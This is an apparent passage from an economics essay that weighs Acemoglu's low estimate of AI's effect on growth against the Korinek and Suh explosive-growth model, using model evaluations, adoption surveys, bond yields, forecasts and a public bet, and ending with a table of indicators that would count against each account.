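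In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tried six recent models on its own work, and none did any task to the standard it expects of its employees. Epoch AI graded the work by hand against that standard. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. The models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. But two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Research at one small organisation is a narrow sample, and a firm may accept work below an employee's standard if it costs far less.

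In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models on the result. This supports Acemoglu's view that AI would master easy-to-learn tasks before hard-to-learn ones, though not his estimate of how much the easy-to-learn tasks are worth.

Surveys of adoption give very different answers:

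| Who answered | Result |
|---|---|
| US firms, Census Bureau, end of 2025 | 18% had adopted AI |
| US individuals, November 2025 | 41% used generative AI for work |
| Executives in four countries, November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% of businesses used AI |

The first two figures come from Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), and the third from the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Much of the difference probably comes from what each survey counts. Large firms use AI more than small ones, but they are a small minority of firms. If nine firms with five employees each don't use AI and one firm with 500 employees does, 10 percent of firms use it, but 92 percent of employees work for a firm that does. Individuals may also use a chatbot at work when their employer has no official AI system.

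None of these surveys measures how much work AI does. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed US executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that adoption was widespread but shallow. Executives reported higher productivity, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived. The gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, less from cutting costs. If that pattern lasts, Acemoglu's formula will miss a large part of the benefit, because it counts only savings on existing work.

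Computing capacity is growing quickly too. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The effect on GDP is still limited because AI is a small part of the economy. If the stock of AI chips earned 0.3 percent of national income and grew 2.5-fold a year, it would contribute roughly 0.3 points of annual growth in growth accounting. This contribution would become large only if that share rose, which requires firms to find valuable uses for the new capacity faster than its price falls.

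Capabilities can therefore improve very quickly without ruling out either account. Acemoglu's estimate can hold as long as firms apply AI to few tasks or save little on them. The Korinek and Suh model is compatible with almost any pace, because the economic effect depends on how many tasks lie just beyond what machines can do. Effective computing power could grow tenfold a year while people lose only 1 percent of their remaining tasks a year, if those tasks differ widely enough in the computing power they require. METR's data do not show whether they do. Measuring how much work firms hand over to machines would help much more in deciding between the two accounts.

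### What investors expect

Interest rates may reveal what investors believe about future growth. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them a higher return. In the simplest models,

real interest rate = ρ + η × expected growth of consumption

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise sharply if investors expect AI to cause either explosive growth or human extinction. Saving for the future is less useful in both cases.

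They support the theory with data on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, where higher real yields were followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. But many of those periods overlap, so there are fewer independent observations than it seems. All of them come from economies with ordinary growth rates.

The rise in rates would be modest unless investors thought explosive growth was likely. Suppose growth is 2 percent a year, with some chance that it jumps to 18 percent after five years. With η at 2, the formula for bond prices gives:

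| Chance of the jump | Rise in the 10-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 points |
| 20% | 1.7 points |
| 50% | 5.1 points |
| 100% | 16 points |

The effect is small when the jump is unlikely, because investors value a safe bond mainly for what it pays if the jump doesn't happen, when they would need the money more.

The 10-year real yield on US government bonds was 2.95 percent on 3 December 2026, according to Lange (2026), in *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that most of the rise in 10-year yields between late February and September came from real rates rather than expected inflation. If the simple theory holds, a real yield at this level rules out a general expectation that explosive growth is almost certain within ten years, but it does not rule out a probability of 10 or 20 percent. The simple formula also fits the level of rates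 poorly. With Korinek and Suh's values of ρ and η, it gives a real rate of 8 percent for an economy growing 2 percent a year.

Real yields have other causes. Robertson cites expectations that central banks would raise rates and heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments, with the US deficit at about 6 percent of GDP. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, used the fall in AI shares after the November midterm elections to try to separate these explanations. He reasoned that if AI had been pushing up long-term yields, they should have fallen too. They barely moved, so he blames government debt. His reasoning is sensible, but a single week of trading that included an election and a strong jobs report is weak evidence.

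*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) used many more events, and its result fits poorly with the simple theory. The July 2026 revision examined US bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

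Taken literally, the simple formula would mean that an average release lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the annual probability of an extreme outcome such as extinction by about 0.1 percentage points. Neither is an obvious reaction to good news about AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, including that AI may enrich wealthy people who save most of their income, or make government debt safer by improving public finances.

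Safe interest rates can even fall in a model with very fast growth. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca, who built a model in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year while the safe rate falls to near zero. In that model, investors differ from each other and demand a much larger premium for holding shares. The interest-rate test also has a practical problem, because investors who expect AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone gain little by betting on it. The money would arrive when they needed it least or could not use it. Interest rates are therefore weak evidence for or against explosive growth.

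### Forecasts and a bet

Economists have generally expected moderate effects. Chow and colleagues describe a 2023 survey of European economists in which 64 percent chose the answer that AI would raise global growth to 4 to 6 percent a year over the next decade. The other 36 percent expected no change. Many who chose the 4 to 6 percent range commented that they expected a smaller increase, so the available answers may have exaggerated their optimism.

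In another panel, the Kent Clark Center's *AI and Productivity Growth*, economists considered whether ten years of AI use would substantially raise income growth over the following two decades. Acemoglu voted "Uncertain", so he evidently did not extend his low estimate for one decade to the next two.

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters (people with exceptional prediction records) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

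This record gives good reason to distrust forecasts that depend on AI improving slowly. But it covers capabilities and revenue. Nobody has yet scored long-range forecasts of AI's effect on productivity, because too little time has passed. Revenue of $100 billion is about 0.3 percent of US GDP, and some of it comes from abroad. Company leaders' growth forecasts go well beyond anything Todd scored. Moll and Imas, for example, cite Amodei's suggestion that AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent a year.

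*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets unusually precise terms for Moll's bet. Growth counts as explosive if US real GDP per person in any quarter through the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level reached a year or more earlier. A rebound from a deep recession wouldn't qualify, because the comparison is with the previous peak. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others.

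At odds of 4 to 1, the bet breaks even at a probability of 20 percent. Each side presumably accepted because it thought the odds were in its favour, so 20 percent is not a forecast they share. MacAskill would give any winnings to charity, so personal gain is not his motive.

The bet will leave most of the disagreement unresolved, whichever side wins. Growth of 10 percent a year would win the bet for Moll but also show that Acemoglu's estimate was far too low. Even the extreme scenario in the 2026 model is very close to the bet's threshold, since its GDP growth of 15.4 percent would be about 14.8 percent per person if the population grew by half a percent. If no such growth occurs by 2033, AGI could still transform the economy in the 2040s.

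### Results that would count against each account

Acemoglu's estimate is easier to test through its inputs than through national productivity. If AI affected tasks worth 10 percent of GDP instead of his 4.6, and cut their cost by 25 percent instead of 14.4, multiplying the two would give a gain of 2.5 percent. That is almost four times his result, but still too small to see clearly in TFP. A statistical agency could estimate both inputs by asking a sample of firms which tasks they have handed to AI and what those tasks cost before and after. A gain above 2 percent by 2030, calculated the same way, would mean that his estimate is too low by a factor of at least three, with several years left in his ten-year forecast.

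Growth above Acemoglu's figure would not confirm the Korinek and Suh model. With newer inputs, his formula gives a ten-year GDP gain of about 8 percent without leading to explosive growth. An investment boom or a run of successful new products could also raise growth for several years. The Korinek and Suh model is distinctive in predicting that returns stay high after full automation, however many machines there are. If the economy greatly expanded its stock of AI systems and robots and the last ones added nearly as much output as the first, that would be strong evidence for the model. If returns fell quickly, people or some other scarce input would still be limiting output.

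A few years of growth at 2 to 4 percent would not refute the model either, because slow, steady automation produces growth in that range and a burst of automation could still follow.

Slow growth can, however, rule out particular dates for AGI if automation proceeds at an even pace, as the 20-year path assumes. On that path, output must rise by at least 12.7 percent in the first three years, even without new capital. If the path had begun in March 2024, output per hour would have to be that much higher by spring 2027, but at the recent growth rate of 2.4 percent a year it would be only 7.4 percent higher. AGI could still arrive in 2044 if most of the automation happened in the last few years before then.

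The model itself would be refuted only if machines could do nearly all tasks, including physical ones, at low cost and the economy still didn't accelerate. An earlier test is how much robots and AI agents that work without supervision save across a wide range of jobs. If they save less than 45 percent, instead of the 89 percent used to get the 18 percent growth rate, growth after full automation would be about 5 percent or lower.

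The thresholds below are judgements, set far enough from ordinary variation to be informative. The thresholds for the 20-year path are based on an assumed start in 2024.

| Indicator | Latest reading | Would count against Acemoglu's estimate | Would count against Korinek and Suh |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth | 0.8% in 2025 | Average of 1.8% a year or more, 2025–2034 | 20-year path: average below 3% a year, 2025–2028 |
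| Productivity gap between more and less exposed industries | No clear widening by mid-2026 | Widens by 1 point a year or more until 2030 | 20-year path: no widening by 2029 |
| Investment, share of GDP | About a quarter | No test, since he excludes spending by AI developers | Model: stays near a quarter after machines can do most work cheaply |
| Labour's share, nonfarm business | 52.7%, third quarter of 2026 | Falls by more than 5 points by 2034, mostly in industries that use AI heavily | 20-year path: falls by less than 5 points by 2029 |
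| Employment in exposed jobs | Gap of 19% for young US workers, little effect elsewhere | Large losses at all ages by 2030 | No test, since the model assumes full employment |
| Share of GDP that AI affects × cost saving | No direct measurement | Above 2% by 2030 | No test, since slow adoption fits business as usual |
| Saving when a machine replaces a person completely | No broad measurement | Above 50% on work worth 5% of GDP by 2034 | 18% growth rate: below 45% across most jobs, including physical ones |
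| 10-year real yield | 2.95%, December 2026 | No test, only a sign of what investors expect | No test, only a sign of what investors expect |
| Growth of GDP per person | Far below 15% a year | 5% a year or more for three years, without a preceding recession | Five-year path: no year of 15% by the end of 2033 |
| Growth once machines can do at least 90% of all work cheaply | Not yet observable | No test, since he makes no forecast for such an economy | Model: below 5% a year for the following decade, with high investment |
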